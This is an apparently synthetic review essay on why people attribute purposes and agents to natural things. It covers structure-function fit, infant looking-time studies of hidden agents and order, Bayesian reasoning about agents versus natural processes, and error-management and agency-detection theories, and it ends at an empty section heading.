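The aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar, has a very long, thin middle finger. Biologists say the finger is for pulling grubs out of logs. According to a legend of the Sakalava people, it is for killing people in their sleep by cutting a blood vessel. In both accounts, the finger looks suited to its purpose. In *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (2018), Liquin and Lombrozo propose that people judge purposes largely by this kind of fit.

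A close match between a thing's form and a function is a reasonable guide to its purpose, because such a match is seldom an accident. Wings have an aerodynamic shape because natural selection favoured wings that worked. But a good match can also mislead, since noses support spectacles well but did not evolve to do so.

Liquin and Lombrozo ran five online experiments with 852 American adults. In the first, participants read explanations of why an invented animal had a trait, such as why "yugrens" have large paws. Every explanation cited natural selection, in varying detail, and some added that large paws are better for balancing on rocky ground. Participants found more detailed explanations more satisfying when this purpose was left out, but detail made no reliable difference when it was included.

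The second experiment produced a similar result when participants compared two explanations side by side. Adding a sentence about gradual change in the population did not have the same effect, so length alone does not explain the result. Even the vague statement that a trait "serves an important function" weakened the preference for detail, though less than a specific purpose did. People who are told a trait's purpose seem to care less about how the trait arose. If so, they could also accept a purpose without thinking of a maker.

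Liquin and Lombrozo then varied how well the purpose suited the trait. Large paws, for example, seem better suited to balancing on rocks than to detecting predators. Participants' ratings of this fit accounted for 23% of the variation in which explanation they preferred. Fit predicted their preferences better than how good the trait or its purpose seemed, or how much the purpose mattered for survival, reproduction or attracting mates.

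The last experiment dealt with the errors that Kelemen studies. The 171 participants judged 100 sentences true or false, and 30 of these gave scientifically unwarranted purposes. Some participants had about four seconds for each sentence and the others had no time limit. On average, participants accepted 52% of the unwarranted purposes. Afterwards they rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each thing fitted its supposed function. "Particles collide in order to produce chemical reactions" reverses cause and effect, but its average fit rating was almost 6.

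The better the fit, the more often participants accepted the purpose, and this held for living and non-living things alike. By the paper's own coefficients, each extra point of fit multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 in the hurried group and 2.1 in the unhurried one. (The paper describes these as increases of 163% and 206% in probability, which overstates them.)

In Kelemen and Rosset's study, hurried adults accepted that earthworms tunnel underground to aerate the soil but rejected the claim that cars have horns to illuminate dark roads. Both sentences state a purpose, so a general preference for purposes doesn't explain the difference. The fit between object and purpose does, since a horn is obviously no good for lighting a road. If people do have a default, it must allow them to judge whether a purpose fits.

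Other results of the last experiment are hard for both theories to explain. Hurrying made participants worse at the control sentences by about as much as at the unwarranted purposes, whereas Kelemen and Rosset had found an effect only on purposes. Hurrying may have made these participants careless. Liquin and Lombrozo point out that paid online workers may rush even without a time limit. Fit also mattered more to the participants who had time to think, whereas one would expect it to matter less if it were only a quick first impression that people correct on reflection.

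People's judgments of purpose were related to their beliefs about origins as well as to fit. In the last experiment, participants accepted more unwarranted purposes if they agreed that "Nature is a powerful being" or that God designed the traits of living things. Beliefs about God, nature and evolution had no consistent effect in the first four experiments, but Liquin and Lombrozo had excluded people who rejected evolution, and all the explanations cited natural selection, so such beliefs had little chance to affect the results.

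Another possibility is that people rate the fit highly because they have already accepted the purpose. Liquin and Lombrozo reply that hurrying participants changed which purposes they accepted but not how they rated the fit. This is a fair point, but they asked participants how well the ozone layer fits "the function of" protecting the Earth, which already implies that protecting the Earth is its function.

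Kelemen could accept most of these findings. People might want a purpose because they don't know the causes and are in the habit of thinking about goals, while fit might determine which purposes they find believable. Liquin and Lombrozo agree that their results are consistent with her account, and they suggest that a good fit might lead people to take the design stance. So fit can explain how someone accepts a purpose without thinking of a designer, but some people may go on to infer one. All the participants were adults, so applying the theory to children is a guess. It is a plausible guess, because children begin to draw conclusions from the match between form and function by about the age of two.

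### What children hear and what they volunteer

Children may not simply be picking up purposes from their parents. Kelemen and colleagues found that Mexican-descent mothers in California mostly answered ambiguous questions with causes, according to the mothers' own reports in two home interviews and about five phone calls. The father in a separate set of recorded father-son conversations also mostly answered with causes.

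The choice of families makes this more convincing, because half of the mothers had not finished high school, and a study of Roma adults suggests that people with little schooling accept purposes for natural things more readily. But mothers may not remember every answer they give.

Parents treat tools differently from other things. Kemler Nelson and O'Neil (2005), in *How Do Parents Respond To Children's Questions About The Identity Of Artifacts?*, found that when children asked about unfamiliar objects, parents usually told them the function. Children therefore hear purposes for tools and mostly causes for other things. If they simply copied their parents, they would become selective in roughly the way Keil describes and ask the sort of questions Greif and colleagues recorded. They would not learn that rocks are pointy for the sake of animals.

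Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise (2018), in *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*, tested the default view against the selective one by asking which kind of explanation children learn more easily. They showed 60 children, mostly aged four or five, pictures of five natural things on an imaginary planet. One group heard purposes, for example that caves are dark so that animals can hide in them. Another heard causes, for example that caves are dark because they have no holes for light to shine through. A third heard only remarks like "Wow, look at this!" All the children then explained new pictures of the same five kinds of thing, and then five new things on Earth, such as a desert and a volcano.

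The table shows how many of the five answers in each test, on average, gave a purpose or a cause when children used their own words.

| What the children had heard | Same kinds of thing: purposes | Same kinds of thing: causes | New kinds of thing: purposes | New kinds of thing: causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.40 |
| Purposes | 3.20 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| Causes | 0.15 | 3.00 | 0.45 | 3.40 |

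Compared with the children who had heard no explanations, those taught purposes and those taught causes improved by about the same amount. If children strongly preferred purposes, they should have learned purposes more easily, and if they thought that natural things have no purposes, they should have learned causes more easily. With only 20 children in each group, the study could have missed a modest preference either way. It still shows that a few examples can change how preschoolers explain nature. Kelemen's single lesson about clouds had failed to do this with older children, and Lombrozo and colleagues suspect that the number of examples made the difference.

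The first row of the table is harder to reconcile with a default. Over the ten questions, children who had heard no explanations averaged fewer than one purpose and about three causes. Their other answers were neither, and across the whole study such answers mostly repeated the question or described the picture. If children fill gaps in their knowledge with purposes, these children should have given more of them. A defender of the default could reply that the questions were about features, such as why a desert is hot, and that children already know the causes of some of these. Kelemen and DiYanni had asked older children why the first river or mountain existed, a question much more likely to prompt a purpose.

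## The view that inferring an agent from order is reasonable

Several psychologists think that when a child knows of no physical cause for some order, an agent is often the best explanation available. In their view, people infer makers through ordinary causal reasoning, which goes wrong mainly when they don't know what nature can do by itself.

The rival explanation is that infants may simply associate order with people, because they watch people stack blocks and fold laundry every day and seldom see wind or gravity do anything similar. Keil and George Newman (2015) suggested that infants form this association in their first months. Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, point out that both explanations predict the same behaviour in a one-year-old who sees a neat pile of blocks. The predictions differ when someone learns of another way the order could have arisen. A person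 who reasons about causes should then become less confident that an agent was involved, whereas an association should persist.

### Goals, actions and obstacles

Infants need some idea of what agents do to infer unseen ones. The teleological stance is Gergely and Csibra's account of that idea. An observer who takes this stance relates an action to the state of affairs it leads to and the physical constraints on getting there, such as walls. The observer treats the end state as the action's goal only if the action is the most efficient way to reach it under those constraints. Assuming efficiency lets the observer predict what an agent will do when the constraints change.

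Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested this prediction with an animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Using a method called habituation, they repeated the animation until infants looked at it much less, then removed the rectangle. The small circle now either made its usual jump or went straight to the large circle, and the researchers treated longer looking as a sign of surprise.

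With the rectangle gone, infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the straight path. Infants who had noticed only how the circle moved should have looked longer at the straight path, because it was new. Jumping had been the shortest way to the large circle while the rectangle was there, but it was now a pointless detour. Csibra and Gergely report the same result at nine months.

The 1995 title credits infants with the intentional stance, but Csibra and Gergely later preferred to explain the result without assuming that infants attribute beliefs or desires. An observer needs to think about beliefs when an agent is mistaken or pretending, for example when someone jumps over a barrier that isn't there. Csibra and Gergely admit that their evidence can't rule out the richer interpretation, that infants do attribute beliefs and desires.

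Kelemen thinks that children learn to see purposes in objects by understanding the intentions of the people who make them. Csibra and Gergely also reject a similar account of how infants come to understand actions, because nine-month-olds recognize goals well before they show any sign of understanding intentions. If so, people can think about what an action is for before they can think about a mind that planned it.

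Infants expect agents to act efficiently even before nine months. Liu and Spelke (2016) found that six-month-olds expect agents to use as little effort as possible. Liu and colleagues (2019) ran five experiments with three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for objects. When a person reached for an object and changed it, the infants looked longer at inefficient reaches than at efficient ones. When similar movements had no effect on the object, the infants showed no consistent response. Infants this young may need to see a person cause an effect before they expect efficiency. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, also conclude that infants don't have to learn about reaching by doing it.

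By about one year, infants take danger into account too. In *Dangerous Ground* by Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months watched an animated agent jump over trenches of different depths. The infants expected the agent to avoid unnecessary danger, and they inferred which of two goals it preferred from how deep a trench it was willing to jump for each. The agent never fell, so the infants must have considered what could have happened.

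The agent was visible in all these experiments. Someone who finds a row of sorted blocks sees only the result and has to infer both the action and the agent.

### Agents nobody has seen

If a shoe comes flying over a garden fence, an adult will assume that somebody threw it. Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005), in *Secret Agents*, tested whether infants make the same inference. They let 12-month-olds play with a red beanbag to show them that it couldn't move by itself. The infants then repeatedly saw the beanbag fly over a low wall and land on a small stage, while the thrower stayed hidden. Finally, after the beanbag landed, a human arm came onto the stage from either the side the beanbag had come from or the opposite side.

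The infants looked at the arm for an average of 8.1 seconds when it came from the opposite side and 6.1 seconds when it came from the same side. Sixteen of the 20 looked longer in the first case. Another 20 infants, who saw a toy train instead of an arm, looked equally long whichever side it came from, so the first group hadn't just learned that moving things come from one side.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the beanbag with a furry puppet that the infants had seen jumping about on its own. This time, the infants did not look longer when the arm came from the opposite side, as one would expect if they look for an outside cause only when a thing can't move itself. Ten-month-olds who saw the beanbag responded much as the older infants had, whether they had handled it beforehand or only watched it lying still.

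It isn't clear why a hand seemed to infants a more likely cause of the beanbag's motion than a train. Saxe and colleagues suggest that hands are the right shape for throwing a beanbag, that hands move most of the things in an infant's life, or that infants already regard hands as having goals. The second explanation is close to association. In a follow-up, *Knowing who dunnit*, Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007) distinguish an object's part in a single event from its lasting powers. A billiard cue makes the white ball move, but only because a hand moves the cue. Infants who look for a hand behind the beanbag's motion seem to want a cause with lasting powers.

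Kominsky and colleagues (2022) note in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* that many have made the stronger claim that infants at first understand causes only as agents acting on their surroundings. Saxe and colleagues speculate that infants expect every chain of events to begin with an agent, and they connect this with adult ideas about illness, the weather and the origin of the universe. Such an expectation would be very close to a default belief in makers. But the beanbag experiments support a much narrower claim. A person was the most likely cause of a flying beanbag, so infants who expected a person could have been reasoning well about beanbags without having any general view of how things begin.

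Assuming a hidden agent may also help toddlers recognize causes. In *Mind the Gap*, toddlers watched a block slide towards a base, after which a toy airplane started up. If they had seen the block begin to move by itself, they didn't seem to care whether it touched the base. If a barrier had hidden the start of its movement, they looked longer when the airplane started without contact, or failed to start after contact. Perhaps they assumed someone had pushed the block, and so were more likely to see it as a cause. This result alone can't show that they were thinking of a person.

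In *The Invisible Hand*, Wu, Muentener and Schulz (2016) studied toddlers of about 20 months who learned that two actions each produced a different effect. For some, the effects then switched, so that each action produced the other's effect. For others, only the order of the events changed. When a hand then appeared, the toddlers who had seen the effects switch looked at it for less time, as though they had already suspected that somebody was interfering. The groups showed no such difference when a new inanimate object appeared instead. These toddlers connected an agent with the breakdown of a regular pattern, which we would not expect if they associated people with order.

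### Order and disorder

The best-known infant study of order itself is by Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010), which a 2014 post on the blog *Babies Learning Language* describes. Infants watched an animated ball roll towards blocks behind a screen. Some saw a ball that had eyes and seemed to move by itself, and others saw a plain ball that just rolled. When the screen went down, the ball had either put the blocks in order or mixed them up.

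Twelve-month-olds looked longer when a plain ball had created order than when it had created disorder. When the ball had eyes, they looked equally long at both results. A second experiment, with a mechanical claw and a human hand, produced a similar pattern. Seven-month-olds who saw the balls showed no systematic difference in looking time.

So the infants seemed to expect that an object wouldn't create order, but they didn't expect that an agent would. Four-year-olds reasoned the same way in another of Newman's experiments, described in the Scientific American article *"Natural Theologians" Are God's Psychoanalysts*. The children heard that a boy named Billy had left his toys in piles and gone out to play. They then saw one picture of the toys neatly arranged and another of them in a mess. Children who heard that the wind had changed the room chose the mess, while those who heard that Billy's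 older sister had changed it were equally likely to choose either picture.

Inferring an agent from order depends mainly on ruling out other causes. A child who thinks wind can only make a mess will conclude that their sister tidied a room, even if she isn't especially likely to tidy it. If the child is wrong about the wind, the conclusion may be wrong too.

Other experiments used simple patterns. Meng, Griffiths and Xu (2017), in *Inferring Intentional Agents From Violation of Randomness*, cite evidence that ten-month-olds expect only agents to produce a regular series of coloured balls, such as two yellow and one red, repeated. Infants about a year old respond similarly to regular patterns of sound.

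### Things that respond

A thing can also seem to be an agent because it responds to what someone does, which psychologists call contingency. In earlier studies, 12-month-olds interacted with a faceless object that beeped and flashed in reply to their sounds and movements. When it turned, they looked where it seemed to be looking. But contingency alone doesn't show that something is an agent, since a piano also responds to the person playing it.

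Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, asked what infants conclude when they see something respond to another person. In their first experiment, 75 infants aged 12 to 13 months watched a furry brown box with a small light on top. For some, an experimenter chatted with the box for a minute and it answered in beeps. For others, he clapped at it playfully and it gave the same replies. For a third group, he stared silently at the floor while the box beeped with the same timing. The box then turned to one side, and the researchers recorded whether the infants looked that way too.

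In further conditions, Beier and Carey kept the timing of the exchange but changed how the experimenter behaved. Across their experiments, infants treated the box as an agent in only some of the conditions in which it responded to him, and adults were similarly selective about describing it in psychological terms. Both groups seemed to be influenced by whether the exchange looked like a social interaction. The infants' selectivity fits the view that they weigh evidence, but a specialized mechanism for recognizing conversations could produce the same results.

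*Agency Attribution in Infancy* reports that six-month-olds treated a mechanical claw as an agent after it had blocked someone's goal, but not after it had helped someone reach a goal. This difference is harder to defend as good reasoning, because a claw without a mind seems as likely to help by accident as to hinder. Infants might still benefit from suspecting an agent more readily when harm occurs, if overlooking an enemy is worse than imagining one, but that would justify the habit by its consequences, not its accuracy.

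### What longer looks can show

Nearly all of this evidence from infants depends on looking times. The differences are often only a second or two, in groups of around 20. An infant may look longer out of interest as well as surprise, so the control conditions matter a great deal. In the first beanbag experiment, fewer than half of the infants had lost enough interest to meet the criterion before the maximum of ten repetitions, and the effect was stronger in those who saw the arm come from the opposite side first.

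Repetition also makes infants' responses harder to interpret. Wagner and Carey, in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, repeatedly showed infants a large ball chasing a small one past a barrier. When the infants then saw what happened on the other side, they looked longer if the large ball went past the small one than if it caught up, which suggests that they expected a catch. Southgate and Csibra, in *Inferring the Outcome of an Ongoing Novel Action at 13 Months*, object that when infants see an action many times, it isn't clear whether they are inferring a goal or just recognizing a completed action, so they tested 13-month-olds with a single chase.

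Some experiments have not worked. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* describes its results with 12-month-olds as "somewhat inconclusive", and the researchers went on to test older children. By contrast, *Dangerous Ground* includes a preregistered replication, and Saxe and colleagues found the same pattern again after making the hand and the train move alike. Both teams were repeating their own work, so replications by other laboratories would be more convincing.

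Older children's drawings also raise doubts about how much infants understand. *On Expecting Things to Fall Apart*, in The American Scholar, describes a 1981 study in which children drew what a box of marbles sorted by colour would look like after someone shook it. Nine-year-olds correctly drew the marbles becoming more mixed with each shake, but six-year-olds showed no such understanding. If one-year-olds already know that mere objects don't create order, it is odd that six-year-olds can't predict what shaking does to marbles. This may be because drawing a prediction is harder than looking at a screen, or because the infants have a narrower expectation about rolling balls and blocks.

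### The odds on an agent

Even if infants don't reason carefully, one can still ask whether inferring an agent from order is good reasoning. Bayes' rule describes how much evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it says that

$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid\text{order})}{P(\text{chance}\mid\text{order})}=\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{chance})}\times\frac{P(\text{order}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{order}\mid\text{chance})}$$

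The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or how likely an agent was before anyone saw the order. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often an agent would produce such an order with how often chance would. Multiplying the two gives the new odds.

Suppose someone finds a row of ten blocks, five red and five blue, with all the reds at one end. There are 252 possible colour patterns, and two of them are sorted, so a random arrangement would be sorted one time in 126. Suppose an agent would sort the blocks half the time. The likelihood ratio is then 63. If the prior odds of an agent were 1 to 100, they are now 63 to 100. The probability of an agent has risen from about 1% to about 39%, though chance is still the more likely explanation.

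The sorted row is evidence of an agent because an agent would produce sorted patterns much more often than chance would. Its improbability alone wouldn't be enough, since chance produces each of the 252 patterns, sorted or jumbled, equally often. In *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues apply the same idea to judgments of randomness, treating them as inferences about the process that produced the data.

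People's judgments roughly follow this logic. Meng and colleagues showed 40 adults all 256 possible sequences of eight radio signals, where each signal was one of two kinds, and asked whether each sequence came from a lost astronaut or a natural phenomenon. Another 34 adults judged whether the same sequences were random. The less random a sequence looked to the second group, the more often the first group attributed it to an astronaut, with a correlation of 0.84.

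But the instructions said that natural phenomena produced the two signals with equal probability. This made nature look like a coin toss, so participants had little reason to consider a natural process that produces regular signals, even though many real natural processes repeat themselves. About three quarters of participants attributed eight identical signals to an astronaut.

The blocks example shows how much such a process matters. Suppose the red blocks are heavier and the shelf slopes and shakes, so the reds tend to slide to one end. Suppose also that this process has a prior weight of 5, compared with 1 for the agent and 100 for chance, and that it also sorts the blocks half the time. Multiplying each weight by the probability of a sorted row gives the following results.

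| Explanation | Prior weight | Probability of a sorted row | Product | Final probability if nobody considers the shelf | Final probability if someone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 100 | 1/126 | 0.79 | 61% | 21% |
| Agent | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 39% | 13% |
| Sloping, shaking shelf | 5 | 1/2 | 2.50 | – | 66% |

The probability of an agent falls from 39% to about 13%, although the blocks are the same. If the shelf sorted them every time, the probability would be about 8%.

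Greater order counts against chance, but it doesn't favour an agent over a natural process that would produce the same order equally often. Random placement would sort 20 blocks only once in about 92,000 tries, so someone who considered only chance and an agent would be more than 99% sure of the agent. But if the shelf also sorts the blocks half the time, however many there are, the probability of an agent can't rise above one in six.

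For the inference to be reasonable, the order also has to be real. In the Scientific American article, the psychologist Jesse Bering recalls seeing what looked like the word "ORBY" in white paint on his bathroom floor for about a year, and occasionally wondering why someone had written it. When he looked closely, he saw only random drips. Inferring a writer would have been reasonable if the paint had spelled a word.

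### When people know another cause

Schachner and Kim tested whether knowing about a natural process reduces people's belief in an agent. Sixty adults saw an animated staircase in which each step played a different note. A curtain then covered the staircase, five notes sounded, and the participants judged whether they had been played by a billiard ball rolling down the stairs or by Fred, a cartoon character who could move by himself. On one staircase, the notes went down in order, so a rolling ball would play a falling scale. On the other, the notes were jumbled.

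The table shows the average judgments on a scale from -2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

| Notes heard | Staircase with notes in order | Staircase with notes jumbled |
|---|---|---|
| Falling scale | -0.72 | +1.07 |
| Jumbled notes | +1.20 | -0.43 |
| Rising scale | +0.82 | +0.87 |

(The jumbled notes listed in the paper are the reverse of what a rolling ball would play, which is probably a misprint.)

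Participants attributed both the falling scale and the jumbled notes to the ball when it could have played them, and to Fred otherwise. On the orderly staircase, the ball could play neither a rising scale nor the jumbled notes, and participants were no more inclined to credit Fred with the scale than with the jumbled notes. So when the ball's abilities were the same, order had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that adults can reason about causes in such cases and don't just associate order with agents.

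The task made this unusually easy, because participants had only two possible causes to consider and knew how both worked. Schachner and Kim also excluded 24 people who couldn't remember which steps played the highest and lowest notes. That made sense for their purpose, but people who don't understand the mechanism are most likely to infer an agent wrongly. Schachner and Kim expect people who don't understand natural selection to make this mistake.

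Learners who know of fewer mechanisms that could produce order will assign more probability to an agent, even though their ignorance isn't evidence for one. Someone who has never heard of a shelf that sorts blocks can therefore reason correctly and still be too confident that an agent sorted them. A more careful observer would reserve some probability for processes that nobody has thought of yet. An adult who has often learned surprising things about nature has good reason to do this, but a four-year-old has much less reason.

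Ignorance also can't explain why an agent seemed plausible to begin with. People move blocks in a nursery all the time, and if the prior odds of an agent were even, the sorted row would make one about 98% likely. Nobody has seen a person make a mountain range, so a child who applies the same prior odds to mountains makes a second mistake, separate from not knowing geology. The child could also be relying on what adults have said about God, which would raise the prior odds for a different reason.

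If this view is right, a lesson about erosion should change what children say about pointy rocks more than Kelemen's lesson about clouds did. The effect should be largest among children who had no other explanation for the rocks' shape.

The hurried undergraduates in Kelemen and Rosset's study are a harder case, because many of those who accepted a purpose for the sun's heat must have known something about why the sun is hot. Perhaps they didn't have time to recall the physical cause and judged the sentence as if they had never learned it. Schachner and Kim's experiment can't settle this, because their participants had as long as they liked to remember how the stairs worked.

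## The view that false alarms about agents are worth their cost

It can be safer to act as though an agent is nearby even when there probably isn't one. When a branch snaps in a dark forest, running from what turns out to be the wind wastes a little energy, but ignoring a leopard may be fatal. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett argue that, over many generations, this difference left people prone to detecting agents that aren't there.

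Guthrie thinks we interpret anything ambiguous as human first because other people matter so much to us, as when people took thunder for the anger of a god. Barrett widened the idea to agents of every kind, including animals, and proposed a dedicated mechanism, the "hyperactive agency detection device". In his account, the device registers that an agent is present, and people then use their ordinary understanding of minds to work out what the agent wants. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, explain that Barrett thinks the device encourages belief in gods and spirits but can't produce it alone.

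### When to run

A short calculation makes the argument from costs exact. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent is there. Someone who runs pays for a false alarm whenever there is no agent, so running costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$ on average. Someone who stays pays for a miss whenever there is one, so staying costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Running is therefore cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

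If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, running is the better choice whenever the chance of an agent is above 1%. Suppose that agents cause 2% of the snapping noises in a forest. Over 100 noises, someone who always runs wastes energy 98 times, for 98 units of harm. That is still less than the 198 units for someone who never runs and so misses two agents.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, write the same threshold as $1/(1+z)$, where $z$ is the harm from a miss divided by the harm from a false alarm. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 25% if a miss is three times as harmful and to 10% if it is nine times as harmful, so even a modest difference in harm can change behaviour a great deal.

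In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) use this reasoning to explain many human biases. According to their error management theory, natural selection favours a bias towards the less harmful mistake. For example, people judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than one getting quieter at the same distance, which gives them extra time to get out of the way. Suppressing a cough with drugs often does little harm, which suggests that many coughs are false alarms. Randolph Nesse, who studies the evolution of disease, calls this the smoke detector principle, because people accept occasional false alarms to be sure of being warned about a real fire.

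In one of Haselton and Nettle's examples, an animal lives among nine sticks for every snake. Moving away from a stick does it 1 unit of harm, and failing to notice a snake does it 50. The animal should therefore move away even when a stick would be more than five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees. The paper describes this as the stick being over five times more likely, but that leaves out how rare snakes are. With nine sticks for every snake, the odds are about 50 to 1 on a stick, as the threshold formula implies. If snakes are rare and barely dangerous, the animal does better to err the other way and ignore some of them.

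### Running without believing

The formula gives the conditions for running, not for believing that an agent is there. The runner in the forest can run at every noise while knowing that the wind makes 98 of every 100. In McKay and Efferson's example, the actor George Clooney approaches every woman he meets because a missed opportunity is far worse for him than a slap in the face. If 2% of women are receptive and he knows it, he gets slapped 98% of the time without holding any false beliefs. Haselton and Nettle blur this distinction between action and belief when they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if" it were true.

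False beliefs also do harm, because people use the same belief for many decisions. Someone who believes there is a leopard behind every noise will spend a month building a fence, while someone who knows that leopards are rare can skip the fence and still run from noises. McKay and Efferson conclude that harmful misses favour false beliefs only if something prevents evolution from producing accurate ones, such as the resources that the necessary brain circuits would use. They leave open whether any such limit exists. Without one, the argument explains jumping at noises much better than it explains belief in forest spirits.

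### Present agents and absent makers

The argument also works best for agents who are close by. In Guthrie's example, which Haselton and Nettle repeat, someone finds twigs in an improbably neat arrangement and infers an unseen person from the order, as with the sorted blocks discussed earlier. The finder has reason to be cautious because whoever arranged the twigs may still be nearby and may be hostile. So although the example seems to extend the argument to makers, it relies on the maker being a possible threat, and nobody has to worry that the maker of a mountain is lurking nearby. A child who is wrong about whether someone made the mountain loses almost nothing in either case, so the argument gives the child no reason to lean towards a maker.

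A supporter could reply that a mechanism that evolved to deal with footsteps and twigs also responds to mountains, as a side effect. This is possible, but only if the same mechanism is at work in both cases. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, reviews 13 ways of dividing up this kind of thinking and concludes that people have separate systems for recognizing designs, goals and beliefs. Varella thinks that all three overreact because this protected our ancestors from harm. But if the systems are separate, an overactive predator detector doesn't explain an overactive sense of design, which would need its own history in which failing to notice design did harm. The danger of overlooking what an object is for is much less obvious than the danger of overlooking a predator.

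### Trying to frighten people into seeing agents

If people detect agents too readily because agents can be dangerous, fear might make them detect agents even more readily. Barrett predicted this, and some earlier findings were consistent with it. In a bargaining game, for example, players were more likely to think they were dealing with a human rather than a computer when the outcome was bad for them.

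Maij and colleagues tested the prediction in six experiments with 233 people, most of them students. In four, participants watched moving dots for two seconds and said whether they saw a person walking. Half the clips contained 12 dots that moved like a walker's joints, and the other half contained the same dots in scrambled positions. Between 48 and 192 other dots made the task harder. Participants in the other two experiments judged whether shapes were moving intentionally or listened for a voice in white noise.

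The table shows how anxious participants said they felt, on a scale from 1 to 5, and which answer they leaned towards overall. A dash means the paper gives no rating.

| Threat | Comparison | What participants tried to detect | Anxiety, threat and comparison | Overall lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures such as snakes and guns | Exciting pictures, such as a skydiver | Walker | – | Absent |
| The same pictures | Unpleasant pictures, such as a dirty toilet | Walker | 1.9 and 2.0 | Absent |
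| Horror music | Neutral music | Walker | 2.6 and 1.9 | Absent |
| Horror music | Neutral music, heard by a separate group | Walker | – | Absent |
| Horror music | Neutral music | Intentional movement | 1.5 and 1.1 | Slightly towards intentional |
| Dark basement in virtual reality | Desert in virtual reality | Voice | 2.8 and 1.8 | Absent |

None of the threats made participants reliably more inclined to report an agent or an intention. Participants did report an agent in about 26% of the trials without one, and they saw intention in 55% of the clips in which shapes moved at random. But when a task is difficult, people make false alarms and also miss agents that are there. In five of the experiments, participants leaned towards saying that nobody was there, the opposite of what one would expect from a "hyperactive" detector.

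A real effect of threat might not have shown up for several reasons. Most of the threats were mild, and the pictures of snakes and guns were no more worrying than those of dirty toilets. The threats were also unrelated to the tasks, since spotting a walking figure made of dots doesn't help anyone avoid a snake. And Maij and colleagues chose their group sizes to detect a large effect, so they could have missed a small one.

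Another objection is that the theory shouldn't apply to these experiments because nobody lost anything by missing a walker. Maij and colleagues report McKay's suggestion that the test is better when misses and false alarms are equally bad. If misses were worse, even people with accurate beliefs and no built-in bias would say "yes" more often. An evolved bias should appear even without a present reason for it. By this standard, the results count against a built-in tendency to see people, though they leave some room for a tendency to see intentions.

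Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, studied a threat that came from the agents themselves. Their 199 Czech and Slovak participants spent five minutes in a foggy virtual forest and pressed a button whenever they detected one of the "beings" that supposedly lived there, though there were none. Half had heard that the beings were hostile and the rest that they were neutral, but both groups expected the same number of beings.

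Participants who expected hostile beings pressed the button 4.9 times on average, compared with 3.1 times for the others. Barrett's account predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). A further test couldn't rule out an effect large enough to matter, so the experiment is inconclusive.

More anxious participants also detected somewhat more beings, with a correlation of 0.24. But they rated their anxiety after leaving the forest, so detecting a being may have made them anxious. Some participants mistook their own virtual footsteps for somebody else's. These reports fit a different theory, set out in *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self*, that people sense an invisible presence when the brain misinterprets signals from their own body.

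### Expectation instead of a detector

Marc Andersen has proposed that people detect absent agents when they expect agents and can't see or hear clearly. In his account, the brain combines what it expects with what it senses, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and relies more on expectation when the senses are unreliable, so it needs no dedicated agent detector. In an earlier experiment set in a virtual forest, Andersen's team found that people detected more agents when they had been led to expect more, and also when the surroundings were harder to make out.

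In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) tested this explanation with walkers made of dots. They told some of their 74 participants that 75% of the clips contained a walker and the others that 25% did, though the true figure was 50%. Participants who expected more walkers reported seeing one more often, and the difference between the groups was largest when the most distracting dots were on the screen.

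Extra dots also made participants more likely to say "no" overall, so they missed more walkers. That doesn't fit well with a detector that goes off whenever the evidence is ambiguous. The effect of expectation is less clear, because participants who couldn't make out the dots may have guessed from the percentage they had heard, without seeing anything different. They probably weren't just trying to please the researchers, since the effect appeared only among those who hadn't guessed the purpose of the study.

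Andersen's account also gives culture a larger role. Religious traditions tell people where they might meet spirits, and rituals often take place in darkness or smoke, which makes it hard to see. In the foggy forest, some participants who had been told about hostile beings later described creatures like Slenderman, a character from internet horror stories, while some of the others described fairies. The instructions seem to have influenced what participants imagined, though not necessarily what they saw at the time.

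Expectation and cost affect different parts of the decision, so they are not really competing explanations. Expectation changes how likely an agent seems, while the costs determine how likely it must seem before someone acts. A person with a 1% threshold would still react more often in a forest known for its leopards. The experiments on expectation therefore don't refute the argument from costs, but they show that psychologists can produce false alarms without assuming a special detector. Participants' general tendency to answer "no" also gives little sign of a low threshold.

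The link between false alarms and religion has even less support. Neither of these two newer experiments found that people with stronger supernatural beliefs detected more agents, although few participants in the forest experiment were religious. *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* describes an experiment in which visitors to a paranormal fair judged whether an unclear picture showed a face or a house. Believers showed no preference for faces, while sceptics more often mistook a face for a house. Even so, *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* used the evolutionary argument in 2026 to explain why some AI systems attract ethicists' attention.

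### A history of costly misses

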